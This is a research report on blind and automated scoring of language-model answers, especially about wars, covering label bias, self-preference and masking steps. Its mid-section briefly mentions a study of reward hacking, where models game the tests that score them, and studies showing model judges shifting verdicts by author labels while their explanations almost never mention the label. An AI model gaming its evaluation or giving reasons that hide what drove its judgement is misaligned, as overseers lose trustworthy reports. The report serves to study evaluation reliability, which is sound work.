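# Blind scoring of language model answers and the reliability of automated rubric coding

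## What a blind coder does not know

Blind scoring means judging work without knowing some fact about it that ought not to matter, most often who made it. Universities do this when examiners mark scripts that carry a candidate number instead of a name. In research on language models, the scorer, often another language model, judges an answer without knowing which AI system wrote it. When the answers concern wars or political disputes, researchers might also want to hide which war or dispute each answer is about.

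### From questions to a comparison

A typical study asks several engines (the AI systems under evaluation, such as chatbots or AI search tools) the same questions. Their answers are free text, which can't be averaged, so a coder reads each answer and assigns it a few codes using a rubric (written criteria that describe each score level). The researcher then compares the average codes across engines or conflicts.

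The coder can be a person. In *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024), an audit of chatbots on Russia's war in Ukraine, two people coded 504 outputs. They recorded whether each matched a baseline answer, whether it mentioned the Russian version of an event, and whether it explicitly called that version false or propagandistic. Increasingly, the coder is a program, usually a language model working from written instructions. Many papers call an automated coder an LLM judge.

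Kryshtal (2026), in *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, used language models for almost every step. Claude Opus 4 wrote 15 base scenarios set in real conflicts, which Kryshtal varied to get 90 conversations for each of nine model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored every conversation from 1 to 10 for insensitivity to the conflict, with 7 or more counting as a failure. Failure rates ranged from 6% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for Grok 4. Among the conflicts, Israel-Palestine and Russia-Ukraine had the worst mean scores, at 5.04 and 4.98. Both comparisons assume that Sonnet 4 applied the rubric in the same way to every model configuration and every conflict.

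An invented audit makes it easier to see how that assumption can fail. An auditor picks four engines, A to D, and three conflicts, the wars in Sudan, Ukraine and Gaza. She writes 30 questions on each war. Each question takes one episode (a siege, an air strike, a month of fighting) and asks how many people died and who was responsible. Four engines answering 90 questions gives 360 answers: 90 per engine, 120 per war, and 30 for each engine on each war. An automated coder records three things about every answer:

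- the death toll it gives, as a number, or a blank if it gives none;
- whether it names a source for what it reports, yes or no;
- how even-handed it is, from 1 (it adopts one side's account as its own) to 5 (it holds every side's claims to the same standard).

Rating even-handedness takes much more judgement than copying out a number. Suppose the coder is too strict and takes half a point off every answer. All the averages drop, but the ranking of the engines stays the same. Now suppose it takes half a point off only engine C's answers, because of something it associates with that name. Engine C falls behind an engine whose answers are just as balanced, and asking more questions won't correct this, since the coder takes off the same half point each time. The main reason to blind a coder is to guard against this second kind of mistake, called differential error, in which the rate or direction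 of coding error depends on the engine or the conflict.

### Engine-blind and conflict-blind

Scoring is engine-blind when the researcher does not tell the coder which engine wrote the answer. It is conflict-blind when the researcher does not tell the coder which war or political dispute the answer concerns. (Coder-blind is another name for engine-blind scoring, and a slightly unlucky one, since it could also mean that readers don't know who did the coding.)

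Coders can be blind to which model wrote an answer without being blind to the scenario it responds to. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), eight models chose between options in nuclear crises, and in one check they could reject all the options and propose something else. Two of the researchers coded the 40 resulting proposals without knowing which model had written each one. But they almost certainly knew which scenario each proposal addressed, because they had written the scenarios and had to match each proposal to the nearest option on the list.

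The phrase "engine-blind and conflict-blind" is a description and does not appear to be an established term. The closest thing to a study with both kinds of blinding is *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), an experiment on reward hacking, which is when a model games the test that scores it. Two model judges read an agent's reasoning, code and final report without seeing the model's name or the experimental condition. The invented audit would need the same design, but with the war hidden instead of the experimental condition.

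People in peacebuilding already use "conflict-blind" in a different sense, as a criticism. Kryshtal describes assessment frameworks that place interventions on a range from conflict-blind to peacebuilding-oriented. An aid programme at the conflict-blind end ignores the conflict around it and may well make it worse. A chatbot's answer can be conflict-blind in this sense while its scoring is conflict-blind in the sense used in this report.

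Kryshtal argues that balance does harm where international courts have already assigned responsibility, and under his rubric an answer that presents genocide denial as valid debate fails. A coder can't apply that criterion without knowing which killings the answer is about. Conflict-blind scoring therefore suits criteria that mean the same thing in every war. The auditor has to check whether her criteria do, and it is debatable whether "even-handed" does.

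Claude Sonnet 4 was both Kryshtal's judge and one of the models under test. It was tested in two configurations and had a failure rate of 17% without extended thinking and 8% with it. Its dual role creates a risk of self-preference, a model's tendency to score its own answers higher than other judges score them. Hiding the war from the judge would not remove this risk. The dual role does not prove that the scores are wrong, however, and a model from a rival company had the lowest failure rate.

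### What clinical trials found

Medical researchers have measured what happens when the scorer knows too much. In many clinical trials an outcome assessor has to make a judgement, for instance on whether a wound has healed or how badly a patient's angina limits them. An unblinded assessor knows who got the new treatment. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, gathered 21 trials with 4,391 patients in which blinded and non-blinded assessors had judged the same outcome. For each trial they worked out the odds ratio for treatment failure (the odds of failure among treated patients divided by the odds among controls) once from each set of assessments, and then divided one by the other:

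ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio (non-blinded) ÷ odds ratio (blinded)

A value below 1 means the treatment looked better to the non-blinded assessors. The pooled value was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so on average they exaggerated the odds ratio by 36%.

Non-blinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among treated patients, but only 18% fewer among controls. If they had been equally lenient to both groups, the comparison would have been largely unbiased. The two sets of assessors agreed on a median of 78% of assessments, and changing the verdict on a median of only 3% of patients per trial would have removed the bias.

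The result needs some care because the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4 between trials and most of the outcomes were subjective. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a systematic review, found almost no average effect of unblinded assessors (a ratio of 1.01) in an analysis that mixed objective and subjective outcomes. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rated the evidence as low in certainty where it came from comparing different trials, and as moderate where it came from yes-or-no outcomes that both kinds of assessor had judged within one trial. The assessor's knowledge probably matters little for a laboratory value but can matter a good deal for a judgement call. In the invented audit, the scores for even-handedness would then be most at risk of bias, and those for the death toll least.

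It is less clear whether any of this applies to a language model. Hróbjartsson and colleagues trace observer bias to predispositions such as hope or expectation, and a model has no career that depends on a drug's success. But its training text contains a great deal about particular companies and wars, and those associations could bias its scoring in a similar way. The trials are a reason to test automated coders for the effect, but they don't provide an estimate of its size.

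### How the coder finds out anyway

A coder may still learn a fact that has been withheld. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had to exclude trials in which blinded assessors had clearly become unblinded. In their example, assessors could identify the experimental treatment without being told, because its ceramic material was visible on a radiograph.

The crudest leak in the audit is a label. When the auditor's script sends the coder a whole record, including the engine field, or a file with a name like C_sudan_07.txt, the coder learns both facts before reading the answer. Random identifiers fix this, as long as the key linking them to the engines stays out of the coder's input.

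The question is harder to hide, because a coder often needs to see it to judge whether an answer dodges it. But a question about a siege in Darfur identifies the war, so a coder who sees it knows which conflict the answer is about, even though they still don't know which engine wrote it.

Removing the question may not help much either, because the towns, commanders, militias and dates in the answer identify the war. Occasionally the answer also identifies the model, as when a chatbot gives its name or mentions the company that built it. The remedy is masking, which means replacing such details before the coder sees the text.

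Masking hides a model's name but not its writing style. Models differ in the length of their answers, their use of headings and lists, and how they open and close. A coder model might respond to these habits, perhaps most of all when they resemble its own. *DelegationBench* (2026) used two coder models from the same families as some of the models they coded, and treated those results as secondary because it could not rule out a same-family style bias.

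A scoring prompt sometimes reveals the result the researcher expects. It may state the hypothesis (for example, that answers about Gaza tend to be less balanced) or include worked examples that all come from one engine and all have low scores. Either one suggests a score to the coder before it reads the answer. People who check an automated coder can be biased in the same way if they see its scores. Kryshtal had two peacebuilding practitioners score a sample of conversations without seeing the automated scores or the scenario metadata. The doctoral student who checked the judges in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* saw neither the model names nor the judges' codes.

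The session itself is the remaining way information can reach the coder. If the auditor pastes 30 answers into one conversation, the coder scores each answer with all the earlier answers and scores still in view. If one answer identifies its source as engine B, the coder may recognize every other answer with the same layout, and a run of low scores may lower the next one. With a language model, the auditor can prevent this by scoring each answer in a fresh session. A human coder can't start fresh, so the best the auditor can do is shuffle the order.

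### Eighteen answers about Mexico, Sudan and Syria

A 2025 study by the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a non-governmental organisation that works on peace and reconciliation, shows how much ordinary blinding achieves. For *AI on the Frontline*, Bussemaker and Freeman (2025) prepared three prompts with the help of country experts. One came from a priest who wants to open a dialogue with a cartel in Michoacán, Mexico, one from a member of a Resistance Committee in Darfur, Sudan, and one from the leader of a Kurdish women's organisation in Aleppo, Syria. On 26 June 2025 the researchers put each prompt to the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Google Gemini, Grok and Mistral. They removed the chatbots' names from the 18 answers, shuffled the answers, and gave them to five IFIT staff members to score.

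The rubric had ten criteria, such as whether the answer asked clarifying questions before giving advice and whether it disclosed the risks of what it recommended. A "strong yes" earned 10 points, a "yes" 5, a "no" 0 and a "strong no" −5, so totals could range from −50 to 100. A second team of five reviewed the mixed and borderline cases. The researchers matched the answers to their engines only after the first team had scored them. Gemini came first with 37.8 and DeepSeek last with 20.7, and the average was 26.7.

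(Accounts of the method differ a little. Freeman and Bussemaker (2025), in a web summary of *AI on the Frontline*, give a scale of 0 to 10 for each criterion. The full results include negative averages, which that scale could not produce, so the version with the minus 5 must be the right one.)

Bussemaker and Freeman used human coders because the language models they piloted as coders were far too generous, even when instructed to follow each criterion carefully. Equal generosity to all six engines would not have changed their ranking, but it would have made the coding useless for the study's main finding, which was how low the scores were.

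The reviewers could still tell which conflict an answer was about. The answers mention Michoacán, Sheikh Maqsoud and the RSF (one of the two forces fighting in Sudan), and Gemini's answer on Sudan gives death tolls. Bussemaker and Freeman don't state whether the reviewers saw the prompts, but with these details in the answers, it would have made little difference. The reviewers also worked for an institute with projects in all three countries.

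By itself, this does little harm to the ranking of the engines, since all six answered the same three prompts, but it matters more for comparing the conflicts. The answers on Mexico averaged 33.5, about ten points above the other two sets, probably because only the Mexico prompt included an explicit request for best practices from peacebuilding and conflict resolution, which earn points under the rubric. A less likely explanation is that the reviewers felt differently about a priest and a cartel than about two wars they knew well.

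The reviewers could see style as well. Bussemaker and Freeman report that Gemini and Grok always wrote the longest answers and DeepSeek and Claude the shortest. All three of ChatGPT's answers end with an offer to draft something. A reviewer with 18 answers in one document could have grouped a fair number of them by chatbot without knowing which chatbot was which, and a reviewer who used these chatbots every day might have guessed the names too. The two chatbots with the longest answers also took the top two places, and the two with the shortest took the bottom two. The study's design cannot show whether longer answers scored higher because they had more room to meet the ten criteria or because reviewers rewarded length itself.

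Blinding also means that someone has to put the right labels back afterwards. The study's methods table lists Sudan as Scenario 2 and Syria as Scenario 3, but the appendix has the answers about Syria under Scenario 2 and the answers about Sudan under Scenario 3, each with its score. The overall ranking of the engines is the same either way, but Claude's score on Sudan is 13.8 or 25.1, depending on which labels are correct.

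## How a name on the answer changes the score

The simplest way to find out whether a coder reacts to a name is to keep the answer fixed and change only the name. For example, the auditor can send the coder one of engine C's answers about Sudan in three separate sessions: once with no author, once with the line "written by engine C", and once with the line "written by engine A". The answer's quality, length and style stay the same, so any difference between the scores comes from the label or from chance. The auditor can reduce the role of chance by repeating the test on many answers.

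The engines' ordinary scores can't show whether seeing the names affects a coder's marks. If a coder who sees the names gives engine C low marks, it may simply have written worse answers.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, measure the effect of a label by subtraction:

bias of a label = mean score under that label − mean score with no label

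If engine C's 90 answers average 3.4 for even-handedness with no label and 2.9 under the engine's own name, the bias of that name is −0.5. The unlabelled score gives every label the same baseline, though it isn't necessarily the correct score. Suppose a coder gives an answer 3.4 under one name and 3.0 under another. The gap could come from a bonus for one name, a penalty for the other, or both, and only a comparison with the unlabelled score can show which.

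### Thirty blog posts under swapped names

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, ran this kind of test on ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. All three models then coded all 30 posts. They did this with no labels, with the true names, and with two sets of false names. In one false set, ChatGPT's posts were labeled as Gemini's, Gemini's as Claude's, and Claude's as ChatGPT's. The other set rotated the names the opposite way. The coders voted for the best post under each title and rated every post from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

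Here is the share of "best" votes that went to the posts Claude wrote, depending on the name they carried:

| Coder | No name | "Claude" | "ChatGPT" | "Gemini" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 42.7% | 54.0% | 53.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.7% | 57.7% | 29.3% | 18.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 18.5% |

Gemini's name lowered the posts' share of the votes the most, and the share was lower than with no name in all nine combinations of coder and true author. Claude's name raised the share in eight of the nine. The exception was when ChatGPT coded its own posts, which won 50% of its votes with no name and 42% under Claude's name.

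Saraf and colleagues report swings of up to 50 percentage points in the votes, but their tables don't contain one that large. The biggest change for the same posts is 41.5 points, when Claude's vote for its own posts fell from 60.0% under its own name to 18.5% under Gemini's. That is still a very large effect, but Gemini's name alone can't explain it, because the researchers changed all three names at once and the votes have to add up to 100%. When Claude's posts appeared under Gemini's name, they were competing against ChatGPT's posts under Claude's name. Changing one name at a time would have been a cleaner test. The test also used only ten titles, and the tables have no confidence intervals.

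The ratings moved much less, by up to 12 percentage points according to the paper. Saraf and colleagues suggest that an overall verdict is more open to bias than an assessment of particular qualities. That may be right, but arithmetic alone could produce much of the gap. Suppose two posts deserve ratings of 8.7 and 8.6, and a favoured name adds 0.2. Putting that name on the weaker post raises its rating by only two percentage points, but the post now wins, so its share of the vote goes from 0 to 100%. A small change in ratings can flip many votes when the posts are nearly equal, and these probably were, because Saraf and colleagues mention that a human reader found them difficult to rank.

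The ratings are also hard to interpret, because the tables for the false-name conditions don't explain whether a row headed "Gemini" holds the posts Gemini wrote or the posts that carried its name. If it holds the posts Gemini wrote, the largest change for the same posts is about 9 points, and the ratings barely followed the names. If it holds the posts that carried Gemini's name, the largest change is about 18 points, and the ratings followed the names closely. Neither figure matches the reported 12. So the study is decent evidence that names changed these models' votes, but rather weak evidence about how much they affect detailed ratings.

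### A person from China

Germani and Spitale tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a large Mistral model. Each model wrote 50 short statements of what it considered the right position on each of 24 disputed topics, including the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Every model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0 to 1 under ten conditions that varied the stated author: no author, an unspecified language model, each of the four models by name and country, an unspecified person, and a person from each of the US, France and China. This produced 192,000 assessments.

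With no author shown, the average agreement rating was above 0.90 for every pairing of writer and coder, and mostly around 0.95. Agreement here means how far a model endorses a statement, not whether two coders gave matching scores, as it does in reliability studies. Such high ratings aren't very surprising, since the models were reading positions that they or similar models had just called right. They also mean that naming an author can lower a score far more than it can raise it.

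Attributing a statement to an unspecified language model changed ratings by less than one percentage point (−0.85 for Mistral, −0.53 for DeepSeek, −0.34 for Grok 2 and +0.60 for o3-mini). All four models gave lower ratings when the statement was attributed to "a person from China", and DeepSeek, the only Chinese model in the group, had the largest drop, 6.18 points. On the three topics in international relations (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), the drop was 24.43 points for DeepSeek and 14.22 for Grok 2, compared with 2.64 for o3-mini and a statistically insignificant 4.51 for Mistral.

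The effect changed from one war to the next, which is the most worrying detail for an audit of answers about wars. When the supposed author was Chinese, DeepSeek's ratings fell by 23.19 points on Ukraine but rose by 1.17 points on Gaza. An auditor couldn't fix this by adding back the label's average bias, because the correction would be far too small for Ukraine and in the wrong direction for Gaza.

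The models' explanations suggest why the scores changed. DeepSeek rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty at 0.85 when it came from "a person" and at 0 when it came from "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's rating of a call for universal public healthcare similarly fell from 0.95 to 0 when the author was described as American. Germani and Spitale infer that the models were comparing each statement with the view they expected its author to hold, which is different from simple hostility to a nationality. If so, the label led the models to rate whether such a person would make the statement instead of whether it is right. The instruction "Rate your agreement" is vague enough to allow this. A rubric with concrete criteria should make it less likely, although the experiment didn't include one.

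### "Human-written" and "AI-generated"

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, compared people and language models as judges of writing style. They took 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 models saw the two versions side by side and chose the one that better matched the style. Some saw the versions labeled only "A" and "B", some saw the true authors, and some saw the author labels reversed. In a second study, 14 models each judged versions written by all 14.

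This is how often each group chose the AI version:

| Who chose | No authors shown | True labels | Reversed labels | Reversed minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models, GPT-4's versions | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, all models' versions | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

People and models both preferred whatever carried the human label, and the models did so much more strongly. The last column compares two labelled conditions with each other, so it isn't the same measure as Germani and Spitale's. Compared with the unlabelled condition, the 13 models' choices moved by −19.6 points under true labels and +14.7 under reversed ones, and the 34.3 is the combined size of the two movements. People and models also had to choose between two texts, so, as with Saraf and colleagues' votes, a modest preference can flip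 many close decisions.

The bias was about as large when Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the models with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI". They ran these tests because the original human label named a famous author while the AI label named a piece of software.

The label affected choices even on a criterion that anyone can check by counting, so a precise rubric evidently doesn't protect a score if the coder doesn't carry out the check. One of the styles is a lipogram, here a text written without the letter "e". The published translation contains no "e", while GPT-4's version contains nine. The models chose GPT-4's faulty version 28.9% of the time when it carried its true label and 63.9% of the time when it was labeled as human. People chose it less often when it was labeled as human, 18.2%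 of the time compared with 38.7% under its true label, though each group had only about 30 people.

Reading the coder's reasons is unlikely to reveal that a label influenced its choice. Haverals and Martin looked at 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model discussed the same two texts under true and reversed labels. The model switched its choice in 32.5% of the pairs and usually changed its literary criticism to match. For example, invented words were described as imaginative under a human label but excessive under an AI label. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) counted how often six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, mentioned a label when explaining their choices. The models preferred answers labelled as coming from an "expert" to those from a "human", and preferred both to answers from a language model, but the rate at which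 their explanations mentioned the source was typically 0% and rarely above 2%.

### Do newer models still react?

Most of the coders in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and later tests give a more mixed picture.

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against a strong effect of labels on models' ratings. In the study, 505 people, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the logic of news comments on a 5-point scale. Half the comments contained a fallacy. People rated the fallacious comments much higher under a human label (3.35 on average) than with no label (2.40). The label had a small overall effect on the models' ratings, but no two labels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

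Haverals and Martin found the reverse, that models were more biased than people. The tasks probably explain some of the difference, because whether a comment contains a fallacy has a more definite answer than whether a passage captures the spirit of Cockney. Nahar and colleagues also collected ratings of one comment at a time, which a name should shift less than choices between two texts.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did find a clear effect in ten newer models. Chae and colleagues object that when a test uses real names, as Saraf and colleagues' did, a coder might favour "Claude" either because the coder is Claude or because the name has a good reputation. (The votes in that test suggest reputation, since ChatGPT and Gemini mostly favoured the name too.) So Chae and colleagues used only the phrases "your own selection"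 and "another language model". The items were sets of 20 story elements that models had picked from a fixed list of 200, so there was no writing style to recognize.

On a 7-point scale, coders scored the same kind of item 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled as their own selection than when it was labelled as another model's. All ten coders favoured the "own" label, but in different ways. Compared with its scores for unlabelled items, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored items 0.30 points higher with its own label and 0.34 points lower with the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for its own label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them for the other. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered the feasibility score, so the direction of the effect can depend on the criterion as well as the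 coder.

The most recent test, *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon mark the writing quality of four documents from 0 to 10. Popov wrote the documents himself and changed only the filename, for example from Document.md to Document_from_Claude.md or Document_from_Chen.md. He repeated every combination 152 times, collecting 10,944 marks. Filenames containing a model's name lowered GPT's marks by an average of 0.09 and Gemini's by 0.20, and raised Claude's by 0.12, compared with the plain filename and the one with Popov's first name. The largest of these shifts, equivalent to 2 points on a 100-point scale, is much smaller than the 12 points that Saraf and colleagues reported for ratings.

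The effects on some individual documents were larger than the averages. Claude marked a book excerpt 0.56 points lower under its own name than under its rivals' names, and an exam answer 0.75 points higher. Across all four documents, the differences nearly cancelled out, averaging −0.10. In a second study with 90 texts written by language models, Popov estimated that, for GPT and Gemini, around 63% of the variation due to labels was the same for every text, compared with only 18% for Claude.

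So the models of 2026 still show label effects. In plain ratings, the average effect ranged from 1 or 2% of the scale in Popov's test to about 7% in the main test by Chae and colleagues. On the audit's 5-point scale, that would be less than 0.1 points to about 0.3 points. A shift of that size wouldn't reverse a wide gap between two engines, but it could decide a close ranking, and in Popov's test the scores of some documents moved by several times the average. The direction of the effect depends on the coder, the criterion and the text, so there is no standard correction to apply afterwards, and it is much easier to remove the label before scoring.

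### How to hide the label

The auditor could prepare her 360 answers like this.

1. She saves the original answers untouched and works on copies in plain text. File formats with more features carry more metadata, which is why Popov converted his documents to simple Markdown. She deletes the hidden fields too. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models whether they had written a given text, and found that their testing software had attached OpenAI's message identifiers to GPT-5.2's answers. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed the tags and sometimes cited them as evidence of who the author was. Removing them significantly changed its attributions on some datasets.

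2. She searches the copies for the names of the engines and their makers. A sentence like "As Claude, I can't verify this" becomes "As [ASSISTANT], I can't verify this", and a company's name becomes [COMPANY] when the engine is referring to its own maker. She has to look at each match, because Claude is also a French first name, and an answer about Gaza might discuss an AI company's military contracts. She also cuts sign-offs and stock openings that belong to one engine. Haverals and Martin removed lines such as "Here is the rewritten version:" before anyone judged the texts.

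3. She puts all citations into one format. One engine may use numbered links, another may put the outlet's name in brackets, and a link can end in a tracking tag that names the chatbot. She can't just delete the citations, because one of her three codes is whether the answer names a source. Instead she turns each one into the same form, such as "(source: Reuters)". If an engine gave only a bare link, she keeps the domain and doesn't add an outlet's name that the reader never saw.

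4. Each answer gets a random code, such as K7Q2. Codes that run in order would give the engines away if she had loaded the answers one engine at a time.

5. The key that links codes to engines goes in a separate file, together with the question, the date and a checksum of the text (a short string computed from it that changes if the text does). If the coder is an agent that can open files, the key has to be somewhere it can't reach. She joins the key to the scores only when the scores are final, and uses the checksums to confirm that each score belongs to the right answer. That would catch the kind of mix-up that left Claude with two possible scores on Sudan in the IFIT study.

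6. She shuffles all 360 answers together and saves the order. Even with a fresh session for each answer, a provider might update the coder model halfway through the job. If engine A's answers all went first, the update would look like a difference between engines.

7. Every answer goes to the coder in a new session that contains only the rubric, the answer and, if the rubric needs it, the question. The instructions shouldn't list the engines under test or mention that the study compares them. In Haverals and Martin's unlabelled condition, the people saw no mention of AI anywhere in the task.

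She should edit every engine's answers by the same written rules and have someone compare a sample of the edited copies with the originals. An edit that makes one engine's answers read worse would create the error she is trying to prevent. Country names should stay in at this stage, since removing them would hide which war an answer is about without hiding which engine wrote it.

The label-swap test is also worth running on her own coder. Scoring all 360 answers with no name and then under each of the four names takes 1,800 calls, and Popov paid only about $36 for his 10,944. She needs to send the answers exactly as she will in the audit. When Popov pasted his exam answer into a prompt through one service, Claude's name raised the mark by about 0.7 points. In a different setup, the name made no difference when he pasted the answer and lowered the mark by about 0.3 points when he uploaded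 it as a file.

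## Bias that remains when the engine's name is hidden

Self-preference can remain even when the auditor follows all seven steps and her coder no longer sees any engine's name. If engine C and the coder run on the same Claude model, the coder may still favour C's answers. Researchers often call this bias family preference when the coder and the engine are different models from the same developer.

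Style is probably one cause of the remaining bias. A company that trains its models to add a caveat to every claim may also be teaching them to approve of caveats, including those in other models' answers.

A coder may also favour text that is predictable to it. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it, so researchers can measure an answer's predictability to a particular coder. According to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), model coders tend to treat probable text as good text. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured predictability in four families of open models. A typical token had a probability of about 50% when the answer came from the coder's own family and about 25% when it came from another. Accounting for this difference reduced the statistical link between shared family and preference by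 61%. This suggests that predictability explains much of the link, though Awuni and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it is the cause.

Overlapping training data could produce a similar effect between models from different companies. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends reserving one model family for scoring, but cautions that the bias may persist because so many models learn from the same text.

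In an audit of answers about wars, the most worrying cause of this bias is a mistake shared by the engine and the coder. Suppose engine C and the coder were both trained on the same faulty report that a siege killed 4,000 people. When C repeats the figure, the coder has no basis for marking it wrong, and it may mark down another engine for giving the correct one.

### Recognition, preference and quality

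An automated coder might identify its own model's text, it might score that text higher, and the text might actually be better. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

To test recognition, researchers show a model two texts and ask which one it wrote. In 2024, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* reported that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could do this to some extent. Recognition and preference also tend to occur together. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) found a correlation of 0.63 between them in cases where the coder's own answer was wrong. But either could cause the other. A model that has to guess which of two answers it wrote might pick the one it agrees with.

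A model may also give its own answers high marks because they are good. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, largely because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference, where a model prefers its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions that the model handled badly.

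An auditor can't measure self-preference by checking whether a coder gives its own model's answers higher marks than other answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface* that this gap mixes bias with the quality of the answers, and they use separate "gold" judgments as a stand-in for quality. Gold judgments are expensive, however, and a researcher who had good ones for every answer would have little need for an automated coder.

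### Holding the answer fixed

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoid the need for gold judgments by comparing different judges of the same answer. They have several models answer a question and then have each of those models rank all the answers, with 1 as the best. For any one answer,

self-preference = average rank from the outside judges − rank from the model that wrote it

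A positive value means that the answer's own model ranked it closer to first than the other models did.

To use this in the audit, the auditor could have the models behind engines A to D rank the four answers to a question about a siege in Darfur. If the models behind A, B and D rank C's answer second, third and fourth, its average outside rank is 3. If C's own model ranks it second, the self-preference is 3 − 2 = +1. If C had written a better answer that every judge placed one rank higher, the outside ranks would be 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2, and C's own model would rank the answer first. The self-preference would still be 2 − 1 = +1.

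The algebra is short. Let q be the rank an answer deserves, and let each judge's rank be q plus that judge's own deviation. Then

average outside rank = q + average outside deviation

own model's rank = q + own model's deviation

Subtracting one from the other removes q and leaves only the difference between the deviations. Anything else that affects all the judges equally also cancels. For example, if all the judges score long answers higher by the same amount, length raises an answer's rank but doesn't change its self-preference score.

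The subtraction has two limits. No judge can rank an answer above first place, so a model whose answers the other judges already put near the top has little room to show a bias. The subtraction also counts a higher opinion as self-preference even when it is justified, as it may be if C's model knows something about the siege that the other three don't.

### Eight models and 620 clinical questions

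Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions that US physicians had asked while caring for patients. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba (Qwen) had each developed two of the models. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, with the model names hidden and the answers in random order. It scored them from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked them. The researchers also instructed the judges not to try to identify the models.

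On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight favoured their own answers, by very different amounts:

| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the other seven | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
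| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

(The last column comes directly from the paper. The average ranks follow from it and from the paper's figures for how often each judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's.)

Even without the formula, the ranks that the models gave their own answers show a problem. If the judges had agreed completely, these ranks would have been the numbers 1 to 8 in some order, with an average of 4.5. The actual average is 3.4, so on average, judges ranked their own answers higher than other judges ranked them.

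Opus put its own answers first almost every time, and the other judges put them second on average, so its self-preference score of +0.97 was close to the highest it could get. A judge's place in the table therefore depends on how highly the other judges rank its answers as well as on its own bias.

Ansari and colleagues got a different result when they compared scores instead of ranks. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, but ranked them above 93.7% of their competitors. The likely explanation is that Terra scores all answers harshly. The auditor's even-handedness codes are also scores, so she would have to adjust for each coder's general strictness before looking for self-preference in the codes.

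For 200 of the questions, the judges also ranked the answers with the true names showing. The average self-preference fell slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15, a change of −0.094 (95% confidence interval −0.148 to −0.040), though it should have risen if the names were causing the bias. The "own" label did raise scores in Chae and colleagues' test, but the items there had no writing style. With the medical answers, the judges were apparently responding mostly to the text itself.

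Hiding the engine's name prevents the other label effects but does very little to reduce self-preference, which depends much more on the auditor's choice of coder. An auditor therefore shouldn't present engine-blind scores as free of self-preference.

Neither the rubric nor the medical specialty seems to explain the effect. Removing the rubric left the effect about the same, at +1.26 on 100 questions. Across specialties, it ranged from +0.91 in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, a spread that chance could explain. In simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient, the effect was about half as large, between +0.53 and +0.62 depending on the length of the conversation.

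The study has no outside standard yet because the planned review by physicians is incomplete, so nobody knows how often a judge was right to rank its own answer higher than the other judges did. Each model also wrote only one answer per question and judged it only once in each condition.

### Bias or poor judgement?

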